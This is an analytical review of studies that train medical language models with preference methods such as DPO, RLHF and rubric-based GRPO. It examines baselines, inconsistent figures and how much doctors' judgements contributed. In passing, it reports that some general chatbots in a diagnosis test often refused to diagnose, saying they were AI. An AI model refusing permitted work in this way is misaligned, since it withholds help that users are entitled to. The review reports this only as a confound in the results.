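Savage and colleagues scored classification and triage with F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The last column of the table below lists the P-values for DPO against SFT, with Llama 3 first.

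| Test | Llama 3: original, SFT, DPO | Mistral: original, SFT, DPO | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.55; >0.99 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% | 0.003; 0.004 |
| Summarization (1–5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 | <0.001; <0.001 |
| Triage, who replies (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 | <0.001; <0.001 |
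| Triage, urgency (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 | <0.001; >0.99 |

On clinical reasoning, DPO produced about 33 more correct answers out of 410 than SFT for Llama 3 and 29 more for Mistral. The two physicians who graded each answer agreed 97.2% of the time, so disagreement over what counted as correct can't explain the gain. For every task except summarization, the researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. They required a P-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05 because they were making several comparisons, and the reasoning gains met this threshold for both models. DPO did not improve classification, and it improved urgency triage for Llama 3 but not for Mistral.

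Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. For Mistral's choice of who should reply, Savage and colleagues give an F1 after SFT of 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results, so DPO's gain over SFT is either 0.14 or 0.08. An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), also gives 0.58. However, the P-value for SFT against the original model is above 0.99, which means that SFT corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. That fits a rise from 0.49 to 0.52 better than a rise to 0.58, although F1 can change when the number of correct answers doesn't. The classification dataset is also listed as 700 cases in a table but 800 in the text, and its four subsets add up to 800.

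The researchers report in the abstract that DPO takes two to three times as much compute as SFT, but they give a range of two to four times in the results. Their timings support the wider range. For classification, a thousand training steps took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summarization, they took 50 and 160 minutes, a ratio of 3.2. Since DPO came after SFT, a developer has to run both. With equal numbers of steps, both stages together would take 3.5 times as long as SFT alone for classification and 4.2 times as long for summarization.

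### Where the rejected answers came from

The exam questions contain expert knowledge because their writers chose both the correct answer and the plausible wrong ones, but no doctor marked what was wrong with an answer from Llama 3 or Mistral. In the warfarin case, the doctor's edit removes a mistake that the model actually made. DPO helped here even though a random exam option may be a mistake that the model would never make, in which case lowering its probability would do little to improve what the model writes.

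The exam pairs also gave DPO a wrong option for every question, which SFT did not have. An SFT run on the same questions with all the options listed would have shown how much of the gain came from this extra information rather than the method.

The summarization result is weaker evidence. In every training pair, the summary written by GPT-4 was labeled as better than the one written by Llama 2, based only on which model wrote it. DPO therefore trained the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama 2. No clinician rated the summaries. GPT-4 also graded the test, and it rated the DPO results 0.13 and 0.10 points higher than those of SFT. The bias of LLM judges towards their own writing could account for a difference that small.

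Triage was the task that relied most on a doctor's judgement. One of the authors, a physician, labelled 2,400 real messages from Stanford clinics, then excluded the quarter that were ambiguous or needed no response. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement with this physician on the clearer messages. Another clinic might route the same messages differently, and the test omits the difficult ones, where help would be most useful.

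### Does DPO give a model "deeper comprehension"?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, which is enough for classification, while DPO "enables deeper comprehension" because it trains on negative examples as well as positive ones. The experiment measures whether answers improved, so it doesn't test this claim directly, and several of the results have simpler explanations.

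The classification results can't show that simple tasks gain nothing from DPO, because SFT had already brought both models to an F1 of 0.97 or more, leaving almost no room for improvement. Mistral's score on urgency triage, which the researchers call a complex task, did not rise with DPO.

The 2024 version of the study also included a task that the journal article leaves out. The models had to diagnose the cause of low blood sodium in 1,200 cases whose wording was identical except for three laboratory values. This is a good test of the theory because word association can't help when the words never change. Both original models had an F1 of 0.18. After DPO, Mistral scored 0.16 and Llama 3 scored 0.27, but Llama 3's gain over SFT was not significant (P = 0.79). If F1 here is the average over the three equally common diagnoses, a model that gave the same diagnosis every time would score 0.17.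 Small models are often poor with numbers, so the failure doesn't rule out deeper comprehension elsewhere. But Mistral didn't learn the diagnostic rule with either method, and there is no good evidence that Llama 3 learned it with DPO.

In triage, the rejected label adds no information, because there are only two labels and anyone who knows that "physician" is right also knows that "medical assistant" is wrong. SFT also penalizes the wrong label, since the two probabilities add up to 1 and raising one lowers the other. Even so, DPO raised Llama 3's score on choosing who should reply from 0.58 to 0.74. The gain must come from how DPO trains, from the additional training, or from a weak SFT baseline. A weak baseline is plausible, because SFT on 1,300 labelled messages had improved Llama 3's score by only 0.03. DPO also had an additional setting to tune, the coefficient β, with three values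 to choose from.

A more modest explanation is that DPO makes a model better at choosing between answers it can already tell apart. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in a model with only 0.1 billion parameters. They used almost the same method as Savage and colleagues, pairing each correct exam answer with the wrong options after SFT. DPO widened the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers about fivefold, from 0.104 to 0.540, but average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. Accuracy improves only when the correct option overtakes the leading wrong one, so widening the gap on questions the model already gets right has no effect on the score.

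Half of that small gain came from a single benchmark, MMLU, where accuracy rose from 29.7% to 32.4%. A version that skipped the medical text before SFT scored 31.1% without DPO, so DPO may have partly restored performance lost earlier. The model is about 80 times smaller than Llama 3 8B and close to guessing on some tests, so it may lack knowledge that DPO could bring out in a larger model. Llama 3's jump from 7% to 28% after SFT on about 4,000 exam questions suggests that it did have such knowledge. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it that much medicine, and it was probably learning in part how to give the short, specific answers the graders were looking for.

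### When SFT gets the same amount of training

In the comparisons by Savage and by Rahman, the DPO model had more training than the SFT model it started from. Savage and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the number of steps at which validation error levelled off, but they had no arm that continued SFT. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine forms of DPO with matched SFT in two medical models that read images as well as text. Both methods were based on 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data. Clinicians did not rank any of the data. Some rejected answers were correct answers into which GPT-4o had inserted errors, and others came from the models themselves. Some forms of DPO instead contrasted a clear image with a damaged one.

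SFT raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions about medical images from 38.7% to 41.0%. The nine forms of DPO reached between 39.0% and 42.0%, and three of them beat SFT. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, SFT reached 51.9% and DPO between 49.6% and 53.2%, and four of the nine forms beat SFT. All 18 DPO results were better than those of the original models, but Kim and colleagues conclude that this apparent benefit may stem largely from additional training.

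Expert review showed an advantage for DPO over SFT that was mostly hidden in the accuracy scores. Two experts examined 40 image captions and 40 radiology reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. Severe misreadings of the image appeared in 82.5% of the original model's captions, 85% after SFT and 50% after the form of DPO that used errors inserted by GPT-4o. In reports, the figures were 82.5%, 77.5% and 57.5%. Minor errors became more common with DPO, so some of the severe misreadings had turned into lesser ones. The DPO model is still unusable, because it severely misread the image in at least half of its captions and reports.

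Kim and colleagues then made pairs aimed at the four types of error that the experts had identified. GPT-4o changed only the relevant detail in each answer, for example "right" to "left". LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose to 45.5%, 4.5 percentage points above SFT and 3.5 above the best of the nine earlier methods. This supports the argument that pairs work best when they differ only in the medical error. The method also makes good use of experts, who identified the model's typical errors while a language model wrote thousands of examples. However, part of the gain may come from choosing training examples about the features involved in these errors, and the matched SFT model did not train on that selection.

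### Training a model to ask better questions

Doctors reach many diagnoses by asking the right question. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs for this skill with a method called ALFA. They defined a good clinical question by three general qualities (clarity, focus and whether the patient can answer it) and three clinical ones (medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis and not steering the patient towards one diagnosis).

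The researchers started with follow-up questions that users of an online health forum had asked patients. Llama 3.1 405B rewrote each question to be better or worse on one of six qualities while keeping the others the same. GPT-4o checked that each pair differed in the intended direction, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% that failed, leaving about 69,000 training pairs. The qualities came from research on clinical communication, but language models produced and checked the preferences. In the main version of ALFA, the researchers trained a separate model with DPO for each quality, then averaged the models' weights.

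The models were tested in simulated consultations, in which the trained model questions an artificial patient and an unchanged Llama model then picks a diagnosis or other conclusion from four options. OpenAI's o1 wrote the 302 test cases, and health professionals checked them. ALFA's headline 56.6% cut in diagnostic errors is relative to the original 8B model, which made 83 errors against ALFA's 36. The 8B model trained with SFT on the real questions and the improved rewrites made 43, so ALFA's reduction against this baseline is seven errors, or 16%. For the 3B model, the reduction relative to SFT is 24%, from 49 errors to 37. With 302 cases, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the difference between ALFA and SFT at 8B could easily be chance.

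The researchers also ran DPO on pairs that marked one question as better overall, without separating the six qualities. These models made 49 and 43 errors, the same as the SFT models of matching size. Preference training alone therefore did not improve diagnosis. Diagnosis improved only when the researchers separated the six qualities, which also gave them about five times as many pairs. For the 3B model, the improvement also depended on averaging. When the researchers pooled all the pairs to train a single model, it made 45 errors instead of 37. The SFT models did not have the benefit of averaging.

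ALFA also shows that preferred questions don't always lead to more accurate diagnoses. In one variant, the researchers averaged six reward models and used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. GPT-4o preferred this model's questions to the original 3B model's 98% of the time, and health professionals favoured them too. Yet its diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 87.8% for the DPO version, whose questions GPT-4o preferred only 65% of the time. The simulation partly explains this, because the artificial patient knows only what the forum discussion contained and can't answer a question that nobody asked there. The health professionals ranked questions from several ALFA models, the original model and people, but none from an SFT model, so their rankings can't show whether DPO improved on SFT.

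### Nursing notes without a matched baseline

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, trained Mistral 7B to rewrite informal intensive-care nursing notes on heart failure patients in a standard professional style. They made 21,210 preference pairs by ranking texts according to source, with GPT's rewrites first, Mistral's second and the nurses' original notes last. In the abstract they describe the GPT texts as "expert-verified", but in the limitations they write that no human experts validated the pairs, so it is doubtful that these are expert preferences.

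Clinical experts rated 100 notes from each group. Average accuracy rose from 65.2 out of 100 for the original Mistral model to 79.6 after DPO, and completeness rose from 62.8 to 77.3. Notes written by clinicians scored about 98 on both. BLEU, which measures word overlap, rose from 0.173 to 0.318, but the reference texts came from the same source as the preferred answers, so it partly measures how well Mistral learned to imitate GPT. SFT on the GPT rewrites might have achieved similar results. The study's only SFT result comes from a run on 500 examples, which the researchers compared with DPO only on perplexity.

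The study's own example is a reason to be cautious about the ratings. In the source note, staff had lowered one ventilator pressure to 7.5, another to 22, and the oxygen level to 50%. After DPO, Mistral wrote that the second pressure had fallen "from 12 to 7.5" and the oxygen from 60%. It had attached 7.5 to the wrong pressure, dropped the 22 and invented both starting values. The original model also mislabelled the pressures but invented no earlier readings. The raters may have been rewarding polished writing, since they gave the source note an accuracy score of 60, lower than either model's rewrites, even though the facts come from that note.

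*OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) ranked answers automatically, which was already an established approach. 7B models wrote six answers to each patient question, and a formula scored them on wording, similarity of meaning and coverage of key medical statements, with a penalty for contradictions. The researchers then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones as preference data. On a measure of factual accuracy not used in training, the models got worse after SFT, then improved over repeated rounds of DPO. Each round also added training on newly written answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the preferences alone.

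### Separating the method from the expertise

Comparing DPO with SFT can show whether DPO learns more from the same data, provided that both models receive the same information and a similar amount of training. The comparison can't show how much a doctor's judgement contributes, because both models learn from the same source. In their triage experiment, Savage and colleagues trained both models on a physician's labels. The rise from 0.58 with SFT to 0.74 with DPO therefore measures the benefit of DPO over SFT on those labels, and a language model's labels might have produced a similar rise.

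To measure the value of expertise, researchers could have Llama 3 write two answers to each of several thousand patient questions. They could then use DPO to train one copy of the model on doctors' rankings of these pairs and another on an LLM judge's rankings. A third copy, trained on random rankings, would show how much of any change comes from further training alone. Clinicians could grade the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their grades may differ from automatic scores, a problem *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) examines in fertility treatment.

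## Medical models built with doctors' preference labels

Between 2023 and 2025, several groups used doctors' judgements in training complete medical models. Most trained a model further on medical text, followed this with SFT and a preference stage, and reported the finished model's performance. None trained a second copy on a language model's rankings to measure what the doctors' judgements added. The base models are now far behind current systems, so the scores are outdated, but the methods of collecting judgements are still in use.

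### Ranking safety above everything else

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe *Zhongjing* as the first Chinese medical model based on Meta's LLaMA to go through the full training sequence, including RLHF. They started from Ziya-LLaMA, a general Chinese model with 13 billion parameters that had already undergone some RLHF. Their SFT data included about 70,000 dialogues based on real consultations. The doctors' original replies were terse, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in a uniform, friendly style, which shaped how Zhongjing wrote before any doctor ranked its answers.

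Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, then ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs. Half came from questions in the training data and half from elsewhere. The guidelines list nine qualities in order of importance:

| Dimension | Qualities, most important first |
|---|---|
| Safety | Accuracy, patient safety, ethics |
| Professionalism | Understanding the question, clarity, asking for missing information |
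| Fluency | Coherence, consistency, warm tone |

If two qualities conflict, the higher-priority one determines the ranking. A brusque answer that puts the warfarin patient's blood test at three to five days should therefore rank above a kind one that puts it at two weeks. Annotators ranked the answers independently, and when two of them disagreed, a third medical expert chose the order. The reward model therefore receives a single ranking with no record of how close the decision was.

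When the model couldn't answer a question, all four of its answers could be wrong. Ranking them wouldn't show that they were all wrong, so Yang and colleagues rewrote such answers by hand to say something like "I'm sorry, I don't know".

Yang and colleagues also compared Zhongjing with a version that had skipped RLHF. RLHF improved safety and answer length most, and professionalism and fluency only a little. They suggest that the version without RLHF already did well on both professionalism and fluency.

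The safety result is encouraging but hard to interpret. "Safety" here includes factual accuracy, refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance, and the test set included 200 hostile, leading or ethically loaded questions. The model may have made fewer medical errors or learned to decline more often. Human experts judged safety, but they could consult GPT-4's verdicts.

The gain in length is weaker evidence of depth. Yang and colleagues treat length as a measure of how much information an answer contains, but they instructed annotators that "overly brief language is unacceptable". Training on the annotators' rankings would lengthen answers whether or not the extra words were useful. Professionalism, the dimension closest to depth, hardly changed, and GPT-4 rather than a doctor graded it.

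IIMedGPT followed two years later with a similar procedure and a simpler algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used DPO instead of a reward model and PPO, and started from Qwen-14B, a newer base model. Their annotators judged 15,000 items, 10,000 from the training data and 5,000 from outside it, and a medical expert again settled disagreements. After DPO, the model improved to varying degrees on safety, professionalism and fluency. As with Zhongjing, doctors assessed safety and GPT-4 assessed the other two.

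A model can rank well for safety and still make drug errors, as one of the answers that Zhang and colleagues chose to display shows. A patient with diabetes asks which blood pressure drug to take. In the Chinese original, IIMedGPT recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two standard classes for such patients, but gives eplerenone as an example, which belongs to neither class. The English translation has enalapril instead, which is an ACE inhibitor, so someone who reads only the English can't see the mistake. One answer can't establish an error rate, but the first criterion in the guidelines should have penalized this kind of mistake.

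### Acceptable or unacceptable

In *MedGo*, Zhang and An (2024) had their model answer questions common in clinical practice. Doctors only had to mark each answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable", which produced about 10,000 labels.

MedGo's developers then used DPO, but Zhang and An don't explain how they turned single verdicts into the pairs it needs. Their only example has two replies to "Hello", with a polite greeting as the preferred answer and "Go away, leave me alone" as the rejected one. If the missing half of a pair came from a textbook or another model, DPO would also have taught MedGo to copy that source's style.

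Zhang and An also do not describe guidelines for the labels or a procedure for resolving disagreements. They were stricter with their test, ClinicalQA, which has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Two medical students checked every option independently, and a senior physician decided the disputed ones.

MedGo got 78.6% of these questions right, compared with 65.3% for its base model, Qwen2-72B, and 74.3% for GPT-4o. The gain of 13.3 percentage points over the base model covers everything that happened in between:

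- further pretraining on about 14 billion tokens of textbooks, guidelines, case reports and other medical text
- SFT on material that included 1.3 million online consultations, questions generated from 150,000 drug leaflets, and about 50,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote and physicians checked
- DPO on the doctors' 10,000 labels.

Zhang and An give no score for the model before DPO, so the doctors' labels could have produced most of the gain, produced none of it, or even lowered the score. Most likely they produced a small share. ClinicalQA is a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on knowledge, and the first two training stages supplied far more knowledge than the third. The labels concerned written answers, which ClinicalQA doesn't test.

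A model could also gain points on the test by recognizing which option sounds human, because people wrote the correct option for each question and GPT-4 wrote the three wrong ones. GPT-4o's score suggests this isn't easy, but a model with a lot of extra training on Chinese medical writing might be better at it.

### Teaching the order of a consultation

Doctors differ in how they conduct a diagnostic dialogue, which creates a training problem that ranking single answers doesn't. Some collect all the information they can before naming a disease, while others suggest a diagnosis early and then ask questions to confirm it. Both approaches are reasonable, but in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained on both kinds of preference either diagnoses too soon or keeps asking questions without reaching a conclusion.

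Dou and colleagues avoided the conflict by choosing one approach. They drew a flowchart, based on doctors' expertise, in which the doctor establishes the patient's condition, then gives a diagnosis or the tests needed to reach one, then discusses treatment. They derived six rules from the flowchart, three for these goals and three for how the doctor should pursue them. The rules work somewhat like a rubric, except that the same six apply to every conversation.

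Dou and colleagues trained a scoring model on rule-compliance scores rather than doctors' rankings of answers. ChatGPT proposed scores from 0 to 2 for how well extracts from 400 online consultations complied with each rule, and at least three annotators corrected them. The researchers trained the model on 1,800 of the resulting examples. On 600 others, it gave exactly the right score 62.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for ChatGPT.

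The scoring model then created the preference pairs. For each conversation, one candidate was the real doctor's next reply and the other was ChatGPT's, both with a continuation of the dialogue. A candidate's total score included the state of the conversation in later rounds, with each round counting 0.65 times as much as the one before. To enforce the order of the flowchart, the formula counted a full mark of 2 for giving a diagnosis as 2 only if the doctor had at least partly established the patient's condition first, and as 0.2 otherwise.

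Dou and colleagues kept the 2,000 pairs with the widest gaps. The real doctor's reply won only 1.2 times as often as ChatGPT's, so in about 45% of the decided pairs the training favoured ChatGPT over a practising doctor. Favouring ChatGPT may be right, because doctors in online consultations are often hurried. But it means the preferences reflect the flowchart's criteria for a good consultation, as applied by a rather inaccurate model.

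The test used 72 simulated patients based on a Chinese textbook for clinical examinations. GPT-4 played the patient from a script, the model had five rounds to reach a diagnosis, and two doctors scored the conversation against a checklist.

| Version of Baichuan2 7B | Key symptoms found | Key tests found | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| DPO, all six rules weighted equally | 19.7% | 31.3% | 42.6% |
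| DPO, with the order of the flowchart | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |

The main result is the rise of 17.6 percentage points in diagnosis, and a version based on Qwen 7B showed a similar rise, from 33.8% to 54.4%. The model in the middle row was trained with DPO using the same scoring model, but without any weight on the order of the steps, and it diagnosed only slightly better than the SFT model. Most of the improvement appeared when the researchers gave weight to the order, which is what the doctors' flowchart contributed.

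This is the best evidence in these studies that expert knowledge made a difference. But with 72 patients, each diagnosis figure has a standard error of up to about 6 points. When the formula considered only the next reply, the ordered version's advantage shrank to 4 points (47.7% against 43.7%). The flowchart also rewards models for committing to an answer. Two of the general chatbots scored poorly partly because they often refused to diagnose, saying they were AI, so some of the gain may come from willingness to answer rather than better reasoning.

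A comparison with DISC-MedLLM, an earlier medical model, also supports the idea that the content of the preferences matters. DISC-MedLLM used the same SFT data and the same number of preference examples as the flowchart model, though the examples themselves differed. It found about as many key symptoms (24.8%) but reached the correct diagnosis only 41.3% of the time. Size can't explain the worse result, because DISC-MedLLM had 13 billion parameters and the flowchart model had 7 billion. With a simulated appendicitis patient, the flowchart model asked where the pain was and suggested blood tests and an ultrasound scan, while DISC-MedLLM suggested more general tests such as gastroscopy.

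### Physicians who choose a note and correct it

LLaMA-Clinic writes outpatient notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. Its preference data came first from another model and then from physicians. In their 2024 preprint, Wang, Gao and colleagues (*Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*) trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on hospital discharge summaries and then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

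Before physicians labelled any preferences, a panel of internists agreed on a "best practice" note format, because existing reference notes varied widely in style and quality. Google's Gemini Pro then wrote new reference notes in that format. In the first preference stage, the Gemini note was always the preferred answer and LLaMA-Clinic's own latest attempt was always the rejected one. The researchers checked by hand in each round that Gemini's notes were generally better. After three rounds, word overlap with the Gemini notes (ROUGE-1) had risen from 0.35 to 0.49 for the patient's history and from 0.31 to 0.52 for the assessment and plan, which shows that LLaMA-Clinic learned to write more like Gemini.

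For the second preference stage, the model wrote three versions of each note section for 147 dialogues. Three licensed internists picked the best and the worst based on readiness for clinical use, correctness and format. They also made small corrections to the best version, such as fixing a wrong fact, which keeps errors they noticed out of the preferred notes.

The researchers ran two rounds of physician labelling and stopped because it took so long. According to a later preprint, *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), it took more time than any other step in building the model. The evidence that the labelling helped is thin. Two of the three physician reviewers thought the notes contained noticeably fewer invented or inaccurate statements after the first round, but the researchers did not count the errors before and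 after.

In a more careful final evaluation, two internists and a family doctor rated notes for 40 new dialogues on accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use, without knowing who had written each note. The notes came from LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini Pro and the three internists who had supplied the preferences. The raters agreed well, and the three sets of notes were similar in length, so padding can't explain the scores.

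In Wang and colleagues' 2025 published version, 92.8% of individual ratings for LLaMA-Clinic were "acceptable" or better, and its assessment and plan sections scored the same as the physicians'. In the preprints, the figure was 90.4% and the model scored slightly higher than the physicians in readiness for use (4.2 against 4.1 out of 5), a lead that does not appear in the published version.

This was a very good result for a 13-billion-parameter model. But in both preprints Gemini Pro, which was not trained on these physicians' preferences, scored highest on all three criteria. LLaMA-Clinic may have approached the physicians' standard mainly by imitating Gemini. The two rounds of internist feedback may also have helped, but the raters did not evaluate the model as it was just before those rounds.

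Doctors' preferences may not always reward the most accurate note. LLaMA-Clinic scored higher than the physicians on readiness for use but slightly lower on accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors who expect to proofread a note may tolerate minor errors if there is less to edit overall. That preference is sensible for doctors who do proofread, but training a model on it could be harmful if the doctors who later use the model don't. The errors in this study looked minor, since one physician who reviewed LLaMA-Clinic's imperfect notes found none likely to cause harm.

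### Tracing an improvement to its source

The five projects differ in who judged the answers and in whether anyone tested the model without those judgements:

| Model | Starting point | Source of the preferences | Effect of the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongjing | Ziya-LLaMA 13B | Six medical postgraduates and physicians | Safer and longer answers, small gains elsewhere |
| Flowchart model | Baichuan2 7B or Qwen 7B | Scoring model based on doctors' flowchart | Diagnosis up 18 to 21 points over SFT |
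| MedGo | Qwen2 72B | Doctors' verdicts on single answers | Not reported |
| LLaMA-Clinic | Llama 2 13B | Gemini Pro, then three internists | Physician stage: reviewers' impressions |
| IIMedGPT | Qwen 14B | Medical postgraduates and doctors | Some improvement on all three dimensions |

Comparing finished models is an unreliable way to judge the value of expert feedback. Zhongjing beat HuatuoGPT, an earlier Chinese medical model that had learned from ChatGPT's feedback instead of doctors' rankings. But HuatuoGPT also had a different base model with about half as many parameters, and it had no comparable stage of further pretraining on medical text. Yang and colleagues credit both pretraining and RLHF for Zhongjing's results, but their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

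IIMedGPT's win over Zhongjing likewise doesn't show that DPO is better than PPO, because IIMedGPT's base model and training data could also explain the result. The annotators had similar qualifications and followed nearly the same guidelines, and IIMedGPT's developers used 5,000 fewer items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method and data are superior. However, the base model, Qwen-14B, had learned from more than 3 trillion tokens before any medical training began, and IIMedGPT's SFT data included the dialogues that Yang and colleagues had assembled for Zhongjing.

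Scale can also outweigh medical feedback. Zhongjing scored below ChatGPT on safety, the dimension its annotators had ranked first, although Yang and colleagues knew of no specifically medical training for ChatGPT. They attribute the gap to ChatGPT's size, which they estimate at about 175 billion parameters.

Testing a model with and without its preference stage removes these differences, because both versions share the same base model and earlier data. The test still doesn't show that the rankings needed to come from doctors, because a language model given the same guideline might have produced similar ones. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the finished model's professionalism and fluency by their criteria, so they could have tested this by asking it to rank a sample of the 20,000 training outputs too.

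Even the simpler test is often missing, although it takes little work. DPO normally uses the model from the previous stage as its reference model, so developers already have the version they need for comparison. Zhang and An could have run that version of MedGo on ClinicalQA without any further training. LLaMA-Clinic would have needed more effort, because the three raters would have had to read a fourth set of notes for the same 40 dialogues, adding about a third to their work.

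## Scoring criteria corrected by physicians

Physicians' contribution is easier to measure with rubrics than with rankings. A language model drafts the criteria, physicians correct them, and researchers train one copy of a model on the draft and another on the corrected version.

### From a test to a reward

Most of this work builds on OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations with lay users or clinicians. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) notes that HealthBench's physicians took 11 months to write separate criteria for every conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, uncertainty and health data tasks. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

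GPT-4.1 usually grades whether an answer meets each criterion. In OpenAI's validation, its grades agreed with physicians' grades at least as well as the average physician's did in five of the seven themes.

Developers can use the HealthBench score, net points earned divided by the positive points available, as the reward in GRPO. Some developers change the formula. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also gives an answer credit for every listed fault it avoids, and divides by the total of all points, ignoring their signs. With this formula, the two warfarin drafts would score 0.36 and 0.82 instead of 0.16 and 0.76. The change hardly affects GRPO, because GRPO rescales the scores and both formulas give the answers to a question the same order and relative spacing.

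*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first tried to teach the criteria through SFT. GPT-5.1 was given the criteria and wrote three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, learned to reproduce those answers. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model memorized the criteria. They did not run GRPO on the same 3,000 questions, so the trial doesn't show that a reward would have worked better on them.

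### Where scores stand in late 2026

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On the hard subset, the same models scored 0, 31.6 and 46.2.

Later scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI began adjusting them for length. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, at 31.1 on the hard subset before the adjustment and 33.1 after it, with answers averaging 1,751 characters. These figures imply that the adjustment changes scores by about 8 points for every 1,000 characters above or below 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to know less medicine than GPT-5, so shorter answers probably explain much of the drop from GPT-5's score, although the two tests may also have used different settings. The KMed-31B report gives GPT-5.6 Sol a length-adjusted score of 41 on the same subset,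 so results from different developers aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI also uses a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which contains tasks from clinical work. The software company Vellum lists these length-adjusted scores from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
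| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% |

The order of the top three is uncertain. OpenAI revised its HealthBench figures later that month because of a misconfiguration, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). LLM Reference also warns that OpenAI and Anthropic score the test differently.

Models can now outscore physicians on criteria that physicians wrote. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who created HealthBench Professional, had physicians answer every task within their own specialty, with web access and unlimited time. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than the physicians. Part of its lead may come from coverage rather than better judgement, because a model can easily mention points that a person may leave out as obvious or unimportant.

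### How ClinAlign's physicians corrected the drafts

Lyu and colleagues began with 103,575 questions from public preference datasets, each with a pair of model answers, and used GPT-5.1 to select the 7,034 that required medical knowledge. The datasets already recorded which answer ordinary users preferred, but the researchers had three physicians relabel every pair and took the majority vote.

The physicians agreed only moderately, with an overall kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All three made the same choice for 55.2% of the pairs, and a two-to-one majority decided the rest. This implies that two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs on average. A physician agreed with the original user on 60% to 64%. Clinical training therefore changed which answers people preferred, but physicians disagreed with one another almost as often as with users.

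GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a prompt that included both answers and the physicians' choice. One physician marked errors, unclear wording and missing points, and a second physician checked the proposed changes and the updated criteria. If the two disagreed, the criteria went through another round of review. The physicians settled 75.3% of the rubrics in one round, 15.4% in two and 9.3% in three.

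The 111 physicians spent 632.2 hours on the project, a little over five minutes per question. At $24 an hour, this cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per question. That is remarkably cheap, but the work may have been too quick. Across all rounds, the physicians completed almost 19,000 individual reviews. Even if they spent no time on preference labels, each review took about two minutes on average, in which the physician had to consider a question, its answers and up to 20 criteria. Many reviews were probably quick approvals. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many criteria the physicians changed, which would show how much the physicians contributed.

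To make the corrections reusable, the researchers condensed the finished criteria into 119 general principles. They sorted the criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and 21 types of task, such as medication safety or interpreting test results. Within each category, software grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarized each group in one sentence, and physicians edited the summaries. For situations that may be urgent, one principle is to use calm language and give ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care.

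For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the matching principles, about 23 on average, and turns them into specific criteria. Lyu and colleagues used this method to write criteria for another 16,872 questions without further help from physicians. A general principle can require an answer to include the timing of a follow-up test, but it can't specify the right interval for warfarin and this antibiotic. GPT-5.1 has to supply the interval and could reintroduce the error that a physician had corrected.

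The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight answers per question. Qwen3-32B judged the answers. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Training usually stopped within 20 steps because performance levelled off. If each batch of 64 contained 64 different questions, the model saw only about 1,280 of the 7,034 questions, and most of the physicians' corrections had no effect on it.

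### What the corrections added

Lyu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on the drafts, the corrected criteria, and criteria generated from the principles. The first three trained versions in the table used the same 7,034 questions, and the last also used the other 16,872. The reasoning and safety scores come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

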